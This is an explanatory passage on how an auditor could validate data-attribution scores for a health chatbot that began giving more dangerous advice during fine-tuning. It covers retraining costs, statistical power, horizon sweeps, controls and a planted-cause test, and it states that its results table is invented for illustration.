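An auditor might examine a larger version of the health chatbot, with 90,000 steps of pretraining and 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. The developer saved the complete training state every 100 steps of fine-tuning. In tests of these checkpoints, the rate of dangerous advice rose from 1 percent at step 700 to 5 percent at step 800. The auditor scores the documents in that window, using the loss on real dangerous answers as the query.

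To test the scores, the auditor retrains from step 700 to step 800 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1 percent of the window's documents. This takes 4,800 training steps, or 2.4 times as many as the whole fine-tuning run. The same test on a pretraining window would take only about 5 percent as many steps as pretraining.

The number of training steps is a fair measure of compute only when the batches are the same size. Lee and colleagues used larger batches in their windows than in the original run, so the 48 retrainings for one window took about 5 percent as many steps as the original run but processed about 42 percent as much data.

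The auditor could use only 12 subsets, which would take 1,200 steps, but the result would be much less certain. To differ from chance at the 5 percent level, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.59 with 12 subsets and about 0.29 with 48. If the measured LDS is 0.86, the approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.96 with 12 subsets and from 0.76 to 0.92 with 48. Adding queries helps less than adding subsets, because all the queries share the same retrained models.

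The auditor also has to check the behavior itself. If removing the suspect documents lowers the rate of dangerous advice at step 800 from 5 to 4 percent, the auditor would need about 6,700 answers from each model to detect the difference reliably. With only a few hundred, the auditor could easily miss a real effect or mistake noise for one.

The auditor next runs a horizon sweep, which removes the same documents from steps 700 to 800 but continues training to step 2,000, measuring the query along the way. With 12 subsets, this takes 15,600 steps, 7.8 times as many as the fine-tuning run. The following results are invented.

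| Step measured | LDS | Rank correlation of observed effects with those at step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 1,100 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The last column uses only retraining results, so its decline can't come from errors in the scores. The decline suggests that later training changed which subsets mattered most. The auditor recalculated the scores for each horizon, and they tracked this change until step 1,100. By step 2,000 the LDS was no longer distinguishable from chance, so the auditor shouldn't use these scores to rank documents by their effect on the finished model.

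The auditor can still test the main suspects directly by removing them as a group and retraining from step 700 to the end. This takes 1,300 steps, less than a single fine-tuning run. Repeating the test with several random groups of the same size shows whether the suspects had an unusual effect. The test would support a claim about the finished model even though the long-horizon scores failed.

For the second seed, the auditor shuffles the data from the first 700 steps but keeps the same documents in the window. Reaching step 800 and running another 48 retrainings takes 5,600 steps. If the two runs rank documents differently, the auditor can check whether categories, such as forum posts or product reviews, still rank in the same order. Disagreement between the runs is enough to show that the ranking is unstable, though agreement between only two runs is weak evidence of a general pattern.

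In the simpler gradient-size control, the auditor ranks the documents by the size of their gradients, ignoring the query, and removes the same number from the top as there are in the suspect group. If this reduces dangerous advice as much as removing the suspect group did, the suspect documents may have scored highly only because they caused large updates.

Finally, the auditor tests the method on a planted cause. In a separate branch from step 700, the auditor adds 50 documents that discourage patients from attending follow-up appointments, worded in different ways. Another 50 give good advice about the same appointments, so the method can't succeed by recognizing the topic alone. The auditor first confirms by retraining that the bad documents cause the new behavior, then checks whether the method ranks them above the good ones.

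The table shows what the auditor could write after each check.

| Check | If the result is good | If the result is poor |
|---|---|---|
| 48 retrainings of the window | "The scores predict how removing data from steps 700 to 800 changes the loss at step 800." | "We could not validate a ranking for this window." |
| Count of dangerous answers | "Removing these documents made dangerous advice less common at step 800." | "We found an effect on the loss but did not detect one on the advice." |
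| Horizon sweep | "The scores also predict effects on the finished model." | "The scores are valid only up to step 1,100." |
| Direct removal of the suspects | "In this run, removing these documents as a group made the finished model safer." | "We did not find that removing this group made the finished model safer." |
| Second seed | "The ranking was similar in a second run." | "The ranking applies only to this run." |
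| Gradient-size control | "The scores identified influential documents better than gradient size did." | "These documents caused large updates, but we cannot show that the scores identified a specific link to the advice." |
| Planted cause | "The method found a known cause of a similar kind in this window." | "A low score is not evidence that a document was harmless." |
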